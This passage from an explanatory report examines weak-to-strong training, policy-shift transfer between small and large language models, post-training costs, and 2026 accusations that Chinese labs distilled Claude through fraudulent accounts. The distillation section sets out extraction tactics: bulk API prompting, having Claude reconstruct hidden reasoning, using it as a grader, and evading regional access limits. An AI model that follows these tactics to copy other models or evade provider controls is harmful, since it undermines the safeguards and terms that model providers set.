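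The derivation assumes that the small model's training included the penalty and reached the best possible result, but Feng and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their own reinforcement learning runs. Without the penalty, the shift reflects whatever training changed, which may include habits that earned no reward. The method also takes shortcuts by scoring each token on its own shift, without regard to what follows, and considering only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each point in the first 2,048 tokens of a solution. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether it works.

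### Results on AIME and the cost of getting them

Feng and colleagues improved three student models by training them on the shift from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B. The scores below are percentages, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, through reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
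| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The Qwen3-4B result is the best evidence that the supervisor can be weaker in ability as well as in size, because that student began 21 points above the small model's final score on the 2024 exam. The gains on that exam amount to 1.5 to 3 problems out of 30. Stronger students gained less, though three students are too few to establish a trend.

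Training on more of the signal did not always help. Training on about the first 6,000 tokens of each solution moved Qwen3-1.7B further in the small model's direction than training on the first 2,000, but its average on the two exams was lower (45.6 compared with 48.8). Late in a long solution, the student may write text that neither version of the small model would produce. Both versions then give that text very low probabilities, and the ratio between them is mostly noise. The best penalty also differed from pair to pair, and a higher score on the shift did not reliably mean more correct answers.

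The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 A100 chips, or 32 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). That leaves out the small model's own training. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B themselves for 1,500 steps, which took about 160 hours on 32 chips, while the same number of steps on the 7B model took about 320 hours. Assuming the 7B run also used 32 chips, the totals are:

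reinforcement learning on the 7B model: 320 × 32 = 10,240 GPU-hours

reinforcement learning on the 1.5B model, then transfer: 160 × 32 + 4 × 8 = 5,152 GPU-hours

transfer from an existing pair of checkpoints: 4 × 8 = 32 GPU-hours

A developer who has to train the small model saves about half. A developer who can download versions of it from before and after reinforcement learning saves more than 99 percent, a 320-fold reduction. In the comparison that counted both the small model's training and the transfer, the 7B model also did better on AIME 2025 than it did with direct reinforcement learning over a similar time, except when the transfer used the earliest small-model checkpoint.

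JustRL's checkpoints were already public, so the scores in the table are for the 32-hour case. They still depended on someone else's reinforcement learning run, whose GPU-hours are not included in these totals. However, the small run does not have to be repeated for each student. The JustRL pair was used to train three, and a fourth would take another 32 GPU-hours, plus a few more attempts to find good settings.

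Saving half is modest when the small model is about a fifth of the student's size. The saving should grow with a bigger student, because the small run would cost the same while direct reinforcement learning would cost more. This only helps if the shift remains useful when the difference in size is larger.

### Weaker in size, stronger at mathematics

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, arrived at almost the same formula in the same month. Their method, W2S-OPD, constructs an artificial teacher from three models:

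teacher(token) ∝ start(token) × [better(token) / worse(token)]^α

This is Feng and colleagues' solution with α in place of 1/α. Yu and colleagues calculate the teacher's probabilities directly and train the student to match them, rather than treating the ratio as a reward. They also use pairs other than a model before and after reinforcement learning, such as a larger and a smaller model, or one small model given a correct hint in one case and a wrong hint in the other.

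In the most impressive result, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student rose from 17.0 to 51.8 percent, averaged over four mathematics competitions. Most of this gain was distillation from a stronger teacher. The better model of the pair, with 4 billion parameters, scored 48.8 percent after reinforcement learning, nearly three times the student's starting score. Ordinary on-policy distillation from that model raised the student to 46.5 percent. Using the contrast between the two models added another 5.3 points, which put the student above its teacher. On programming, the student improved from 57.6 to 60.9 but remained below the teacher's 61.5.

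Yu and colleagues also ran the test with two models that were weaker than the student. The ordinary Qwen3-4B scored 14.9 percent on the mathematics competitions and Qwen3-0.6B scored 1.7 percent. Training on the difference between them raised the student's score from 17.0 to 23.0 percent and needed no reinforcement learning on any model. Nearly half of the improvement came from one of the four competitions, and the gain on programming was 1.2 points. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one, which was closer in ability to the 4B model, reduced the student's final mathematics score to 21.7 percent. Correct and wrong hints raised the student's score only to 18.4 percent and required a worked solution for every training problem.

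Even the rise to 51.8 may be less than it seems. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, but Yu and colleagues switched this off. Their 8B student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.1 to 68.9. Feng and colleagues' smaller Qwen3-4B, apparently with long reasoning on, scored 72.5 on the same exam before any transfer. The comparison is rough because the tests used different length limits and sampling settings. Still, much of the 8B student's gain may come from an ability that Alibaba had already trained into it and that any user can switch on. The same goes for one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, which used Qwen3-4B with long reasoning off. The model reached 63.5 percent on AIME 2025 through transfer, the same score as through direct reinforcement learning, but the original model scores 65.6 with long reasoning on. These results fit the elicitation theory well, but a follower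 gains little from them that the downloaded model lacked.

The training carried over to other subjects. After learning only from mathematics, the 8B student's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 38.9 to 56.5 percent, compared with 54.4 percent after ordinary distillation. The run also used little compute. Its 100 steps took about 17 minutes each on two of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 58 GPU-hours in total, again excluding the small model's reinforcement learning.

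### Adding the answer checker back

The shift contains only the improvements that the small model made. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026), Park, Bae and colleagues argue that a student trained only on this shift may inherit that limit. Their method returns to reinforcement learning on the large model and uses the small one to speed it up.

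An automatic checker marks the student's answers, and these marks determine how training should adjust the probabilities at each token. The method splits this adjustment into a part along the direction of the small model's shift and a part at right angles to it, then enlarges the first part by half. An adjustment of 4 units along the shift and 3 units across it becomes 6 along and 3 across. An adjustment of 4 units against the shift becomes 6 against it, so the student can also move away from the small model faster. When the checker's feedback produces no adjustment, there is nothing to enlarge, so the checker alone still determines where training can settle.

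Park and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter students and 4-billion-parameter supervisors to compare the methods on AIME 2024, Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, and a set of string-manipulation problems.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | String manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
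| Direct On-Policy Distillation | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| Imitating the small model's correct solutions | 45.4 | 62.5 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| On-policy reverse distillation | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |

Imitating correct solutions closed 94 percent of the gap in Yuan and colleagues' best case. Direct On-Policy Distillation comes last among the trained students, behind the reinforcement learning it had beaten in Feng and colleagues' own tests. Park and colleagues took its settings from the original paper, but Feng and colleagues had found that the best settings depend on the models, so better tuning might raise its score. The figures are also averages over five points during training, which favors methods that learn quickly. Reverse distillation needed 33 to 67 percent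 fewer updates than plain reinforcement learning to reach the small model's level, but each update took about 12 percent longer.

The small models in this table, too, were better at the tasks than the students they helped to train. In a further test, a mediocre supervisor was still useful. A small model taken from partway through its training solved only 29 percent of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, but its student reached about 88 percent.

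On another puzzle, Color Cube, the shift included an unwanted habit. The small model had learned early in training to write much shorter answers, and the student copied this. It improved quickly but then stalled at 52.5 percent, below plain reinforcement learning. When the researchers measured the shift from step 30, after most of the shortening had happened, instead of from step 0, the student reached 89.5 percent. Someone who downloads only the first and last versions of a small model could not make this correction.

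Reverse distillation also fails when the student gets almost nothing right, because the student can't learn from a checker that rejects every attempt. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student that rarely produced a valid answer to Knights and Knaves, the method's score stayed below 20 percent, while ordinary distillation from a larger teacher reached 40.5 percent. Cost is the bigger drawback for a developer with little money, because the method still runs reinforcement learning on the large model. It can save perhaps half of that expense but cannot match the 320-fold saving from downloading a ready-made pair.

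A related method, from *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), also keeps the correct answers. It mixes an older, weaker version of a model into its fine-tuning to expose the wrong tokens the model might still choose, then trains the combination toward the right ones. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this raised mathematics scores by up to 5.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

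The largest student in these experiments, which Park and colleagues trained on programming, had 14 billion parameters. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools to answer questions about images. The Direct On-Policy Distillation paper reports results only for mathematics, with students of up to 7 billion parameters, and the W2S-OPD paper only for one 8-billion-parameter student trained on mathematics and code. Geng and colleagues covered the widest range of ordinary chatbot skills, with students of 3 to 8 billion parameters. None of the teams trained a model on hacking or laboratory biology. All the students were much smaller than DeepSeek's V4, which has on the order of a trillion parameters, and none was much more than five times the size of the better small model.

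## What these methods need, and who has it

Nearly every student model in the experiments so far had already learned a good deal about its subject before a weak model supervised it, so it is unclear whether weak supervision can create an ability or only draw out one that came from pre-training. If it only draws abilities out, anyone who wants a strong model must first get a strong base model and the chips to train it.

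### Does post-training create abilities?

Researchers have mostly argued about this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that models trained this way remain bounded by their base models. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning raises pass@1 considerably, but the base model often catches up when given enough attempts, which suggests that training only made occasional successes more frequent. However, a model given hundreds of attempts may also get some answers right by luck, so pass@k can overstate the base model's ability.

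In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in a model's answers the improvement from reinforcement learning came from. The training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 percent of the time. The score rose to 18.4 percent, nine-tenths of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain. If so few tokens can bring out an ability, the base model probably had most of it already. But each borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes afterward, and the solutions became nearly twice as long.

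*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by combining simpler ones. The best evidence for this comes from models whose training data the researchers controlled completely. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, improved pass@128 as well, even on problems of 15 to 20 operations that the base model had almost never solved. On problems set in an unfamiliar context, reinforcement learning failed when examples from that context made up 0.1 percent of the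 pre-training data or less, and succeeded when they made up 1 percent.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string one place to the left and to add 3 to its first digit, so that 12345 becomes 23451 and then 53451. All three did each step almost perfectly on its own, but none solved a single held-out problem that combined the steps, even in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward. Training one of these two, Qwen3-1.7B, on just 100 combined examples raised its success rate to 6 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45 percent. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) rose from 18 to 48 percent, so reinforcement learning did more than make it repeat old successes. The third model, Gemma, went from zero to 48 percent without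 any combined examples, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to teach a model new combinations of skills it already has, provided the model sometimes succeeds by itself. When it never does, someone has to supply what it lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 in several model families, but in its method a teacher guides the model on problems at or beyond the model's limit.

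Training on a small model's policy shift is probably even more restricted. The shift multiplies the student's own probabilities, so if a necessary token has a one-in-a-million chance, tripling it gives only three in a million. Feng and colleagues' version does not reinforce any tokens outside the student's top 16.

### Why Qwen learned and Llama did not

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how poor a reward reinforcement learning can tolerate. By "weak supervision" they mean a bad training signal, not a smaller model. They used as few as eight problems, or an answer key with many wrong answers, or no key, counting the model's own most common answer as correct. The results are relevant here because a weak supervisor's labels are much like a faulty answer key.

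Trained on eight mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32 points on the MATH-500 benchmark before its training reward leveled off. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is twice as large, gained 11. Llama nearly reached its maximum reward in 55 steps, compared with 170 for Qwen, but it had largely memorized the answers. The researchers used another model to check Llama's correct solutions, and the reasoning often did not support the answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70 percent of the answer key was wrong, while Llama's results got worse at 50 percent. Without an answer key, only Qwen models that had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics improved.

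Qwen had similar trouble with graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data. The researchers attributed the difference to what each model had already learned, and tried to give Llama what it lacked. They continued the pre-training of Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. Separately, they fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces (long written-out solutions) or with only the final solutions. Then they repeated the reinforcement learning.

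| Preparation of Llama-3.2-3B-Base | Eight problems | 70% of answers wrong | No answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Further pre-training, final solutions only | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Further pre-training, reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Further pre-training seems to teach the model the mathematics, and the traces seem to teach it to reach its answer by reasoning, so that the reward strengthens the reasoning instead of a memorized answer. Meta's own post-trained version, which had extensive instruction tuning, did not improve in any of the three settings. The repair has been shown only in mathematics and on one small model. It also needs good reasoning traces, which somebody has to write or generate with a model that already reasons well.

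### How pre-training makes weak labels useful

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment like OpenAI's on 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken throughout pre-training. A one-billion-parameter model from the same family labeled which chat replies were more helpful or harmless, and each saved version trained on those labels. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones did, but the benefit leveled off before pre-training ended. A good predictor of a student's success was how easily a simple classifier could separate good replies from bad ones using the student's activations from before it trained on the weak labels.

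The design favors this result because Yao and colleagues froze each model and trained only a single layer on top, so the labels could not have added knowledge to the model underneath. Their proof, for a much simpler kind of model, explains why the starting point matters. As in Geng and colleagues' proof, the model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A random arrow is almost at right angles to the correct one, and in the setting they study, training barely moves it even when the labels are right. If pre-training has already turned the arrow close enough to the correct one, weak labels pull it closer until the supervisor's bias stops it. Even in the best case, the proof requires the arrow to start within about 6 degrees of the correct one, but in simulations up to about 50 degrees was close enough.

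A cheap training signal therefore does not replace a strong base model. A developer whose base model lacks knowledge of a subject has to add it by further pre-training, as Rahman and colleagues did. They used 52 billion tokens, which was about 0.6 percent of Llama's original training data but about 50 times the number in the reasoning traces.

### Base weights and hardware

By late 2026 anyone could download very large models. The models in the table below all use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number used per token largely determines how much computation it takes. The figures come from Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026), and TrustList's *Ergo launch*. The file size for Kimi K3 comes from the cloud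 company Hyperstack.

| Model | Developer and date of release | Total parameters | Active per token | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB (4-bit) |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | about 0.5 TB if stored at 4 bits |
| Ergo | Amazon, December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.63 TB (4-bit) to 2.22 TB (16-bit) |

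Developers have already post-trained these models heavily, so a weak supervisor may have little left to draw out of them, and they may already have learned some of what it teaches. Base models of this size, which have had no post-training, are harder to find. Moonshot published one for its older K2 series, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* page names that base model as the starting point for a later trillion-parameter model.

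Running such a model takes one well-equipped server. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for Kimi K3, and the older K2.6 runs on eight H200s. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100s, which it rents out for $64 an hour. Ergo may be harder to run, because Amazon optimized it for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

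Training takes far more memory than running a model. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter, to hold the weights, the adjustments and a running record of past adjustments. For Kimi K3 that is about 45 terabytes, the memory of some 250 B200 chips, not counting what is needed to process text. Developers can avoid most of this by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. They can also pay someone else to handle the hardware. Since December 2025, Thinking Machines' *Tinker* service has let any customer fine-tune the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

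### Problems, staff and a suitable pair

Mathematics has plenty of problems with checkable answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained on a public set called DAPO-Math-17k, and Rahman and colleagues drew on public collections for mathematics, science and puzzles. Long tasks that involve tools are harder to supply, because each needs a working environment and an automatic test of the result. Companies with money may have their clearest advantage here. Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score from 28 to 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Amazon (2026) measured only 30 percent for Large 4 on the same test, so some of that gain may depend on how the test is run.

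Few people have trained a model across hundreds of chips, and that experience is probably the hardest thing for a small organization to find. AI agents can do part of the work. Nine copies of Claude found Wen and colleagues' labeling recipe at a cost of $18,000. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents post-train other models, the downloadable Kimi K3 scores 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Neither result involved training a trillion-parameter model.

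The last requirement is a suitable weak model, or a pair of them. Someone who only wants a small model's written answers can use almost any model. The policy shift limits the choice more, because it compares probabilities token by token and is simplest when all the models divide text into the same tokens. Most of the pairs in these experiments come from the Qwen and Llama families. A developer who wants to train Kimi K3 may first have to make a matching pair by running reinforcement learning on a small model with the same vocabulary.

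Choosing a close relative may have a cost, however. Dong, in *Understanding Post-training through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, analyzes a simplified case in which both models could represent the right answer and the supervisor's errors come only from learning on a few noisy labels. Each model relies on a certain number of features, some of them shared:

student's error ÷ supervisor's error = [shared + (student's features ÷ examples) × (supervisor's features − shared)] ÷ supervisor's features

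Suppose the supervisor uses 100 features and the student 50, and the student learns from 5,000 examples. If they share 40 features, the ratio is (40 + 0.01 × 60) / 100, or about 0.41. If they share only 10, it falls to 0.11. The supervisor's mistakes on features that the student lacks act as random noise in the student's training and average out. By this reasoning, the best supervisor is one unlike the student, but models with the same vocabulary usually come from the same developer and have learned from similar data.

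### What it would cost

There is no standard price for post-training a model as large as Kimi K3, but the smaller experiments allow a rough estimate. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the difference between two small models in 58 GPU-hours on B200 chips. Assume that cost grows in proportion to active parameters, that the number of training tokens stays the same, and that spreading so large a model over hundreds of chips makes each chip a third as productive. The factor of three is a guess. Together AI lists B200s for post-training at $11 an hour without its current discount, so one run would cost

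58 × (104 / 8) × 3 × $11 ≈ $25,000

For comparison, Ettinger and colleagues' post-training of Olmo 3 took 9 days on 1,024 chips for a model with 32 billion parameters. With the same assumptions, and the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charges for H100s, a conventional recipe would cost

9 × 24 × 1,024 × (104 / 32) × 3 × $2 ≈ $4.3 million

The cheap run could easily cost several times more. Yu and colleagues switched off long reasoning, but Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers. Solutions five times as long would raise the cost to about $125,000, and ten attempts to find good settings would bring it to $1.25 million. Neither figure includes wages or data preparation, and the first also excludes the cost of making the small pair. The two runs would also produce different things, because Olmo's recipe trains an all-round assistant, while Yu and colleagues' method has so far taught only mathematics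 and programming.

Both sums are small compared with the cost of training the model itself. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen. At $11 per chip-hour, that would cost about $63 million, though a company with its own data centers pays less. A follower who downloads the weights avoids that expense, so the decision to publish a large model probably matters more to followers than any discount on post-training.

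### Who gains what

An individual with rented GPUs can already afford the published experiments. Feng and colleagues' transfer took 32 GPU-hours, which would cost $64 at $2 an hour. The same amount would pay for an hour of running Kimi K3 on Hyperstack's H100s. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training an 8-billion-parameter model on Tinker. At that rate, a billion tokens of reasoning traces would cost about $440, and 52 billion tokens of further pre-training would cost about $23,000. The result would be a better small model, but most people who want general ability would do better to use a large one that somebody else has finished training. The methods are more useful to an individual who wants a model with one narrow skill.

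A start-up might attempt to train a very large model for $25,000 but not for $4.3 million. It could train a small model on problems from its own field and then transfer the improvement to a large one. It would still need engineers, a pair of models with the right vocabulary and a way to check answers. If its field is mathematics or programming, it would also be competing with the reinforcement learning that Moonshot or Amazon has already done.

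A well-funded rival such as Mistral is better placed to use these methods than either of them. It has its own base model, it can build small models with the same vocabulary, and it already has the chips. Saving a few million dollars matters less to such a company than testing a recipe on a small model and passing on what works to a larger one. The base model limits how much these methods can help. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Cheaper methods might help close that gap if it comes mostly from post-training, but not if the stronger model learned more in pre-training.

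Frontier laboratories have the strongest base models, and so the most capability for a weak signal to draw out. So far, though, there is little evidence that they need weak supervisors for ordinary post-training, and Wen and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no clear gain. Weak supervisors may be more useful to them on tasks that their staff can no longer judge.

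## Distillation from frontier models

The leading companies sell access to their models by the token. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the answers to build competing models, but a customer can ignore them. How much a follower can copy depends on how much of the model's work it can see and how long it can keep its access.

### What a rival can take

A laboratory that wants to distill a rival's model first chooses a skill, such as fixing bugs in code, and writes or generates thousands of prompts that require it. It sends these to the model through the rival's application programming interface (API). It then discards the bad answers, which it can find by running them if they are code, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

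AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one such project. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

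The reasoning that leads to an answer is more valuable than the answer, so companies try to hide it. OpenAI did not show users the reasoning o1 wrote before it replied, though Nolan (2025) pointed out in Fortune that its step-by-step replies might be enough to train a rival. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reconstruction may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be good training material because a student model can learn a way of working even from imperfect solutions.

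The rival's model can also grade the student's answers. The student generates several answers to a task, the rival's model scores each one against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This makes reinforcement learning possible on tasks that have no answer key, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude in this way. Distillers also use the rival's model to generate tasks, because good tasks are among the hardest things for a follower to get. Anthropic describes laboratories generating tens of thousands of them for reinforcement learning.

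The API does not give the customer the model's weights, so the buyer cannot run or modify the teacher. It also withholds most or all of the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. An answer shows only which token the model happened to choose. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher writes "wait" 30 percent of the time. Even if a rival could restart the teacher from that exact point 100 times, its estimate would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points:

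√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

That is for one token, and on-policy distillation and the policy shift both need the probability of each of the thousands of tokens the student writes. In practice, both methods therefore require a teacher whose weights the developer has.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and many reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations that users posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

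However, the copies did no better than their base models on benchmarks of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and neat lists without its knowledge. In one example from the paper, a copy explains a machine learning method in the same format as ChatGPT but gets all of it wrong.

Copying a narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, the copies came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that training on a modest amount of copied text cannot replace what a stronger model learned in pre-training, and that open developers would gain more from better base models.

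*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) showed how much a narrow skill could include. It describes a 671-billion-parameter model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and several smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it and published. The smaller models outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. One of them, R1-Distill-7B, was a student in Feng and colleagues' experiments, where it scored 56.7 percent on the 2024 AIME before further training. DeepSeek's V3, almost a hundred times larger but not trained to reason at length, scored 39.2 percent on that exam, and R1 itself scored 79.8. The test settings may have differed, but the small model's advantage over V3 is large.

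This result is compatible with the one from 2023. A mathematics exam tests method more than knowledge of facts, and a written solution shows the whole method. Base models had also improved a lot in two years. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it could train on all of R1's reasoning, which a company copying a closed model through an API does not get.

Researchers at OpenAI suspected that R1 was itself partly distilled from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek did not publish the training data. The best evidence for its claim is R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no examples to imitate. Rewards for correct answers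 in the right format raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The base model, however, may have already learned from a frontier developer's models. Guo and colleagues say they pre-trained it only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that reinforcement learning worked because the base model's guesses were already good, and suggests that those answers may be one reason. If so, part of the distillation happened without anyone using an API.

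### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP.

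| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the prompts were for |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording answers to avoid censored topics |

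Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, request metadata and other traces. It says that in Moonshot's case these matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for restrictions on chip sales to China. SCSP warns that all the counts are the provider's allegations.

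It is hard to tell from the counts how much the copying helped. If we guess that an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. That is about a hundred times the most Gudibande and colleagues used, but only about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pre-training. DeepSeek's share would be about 150 million tokens. Even that could be useful in post-training, where Rahman and colleagues needed reasoning traces for only 43,500 problems to help make Llama trainable.

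Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller that can switch this fast can start copying a new model soon after its release, though it still has to train its own.

The US government has since taken up the accusation. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).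 It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

The advisory names specific models, so readers can check some of its claims. For example, it says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its list of Moonshot's sources also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so a model's presence on the list does not by itself mean anyone evaded access controls.

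The list for DeepSeek has a bigger problem, because most of the models on it were not yet available when DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the dozen American models listed to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, though DeepSeek did update R1 on May 28, 2025.

| American models on the list | Release | Available before the first R1? | Available before the R1 update? |
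|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | February to April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | No | No |

(The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the names of any OpenAI models. They may refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

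The list makes more sense if "V3" includes later versions. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December, by which time all the American models on the list were available. But the agencies do not mention these versions, and the dates they give rule out part of the list, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been released by the middle of 2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say or the list mixes several periods.

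DeepSeek could not have distilled the original R1, the model that alarmed American companies, from versions released later. At most a few of the listed models existed when DeepSeek trained R1, and the list does not include o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but the published evidence is more useful for understanding DeepSeek's later models than how it first caught up.

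### How much of the gap distillation explains

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral and common technique, says that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale, and promises countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Xinhua's longer Chinese text, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), also accuses some American companies of abusing their market position through broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also called the accusations unfounded and complained of smears.

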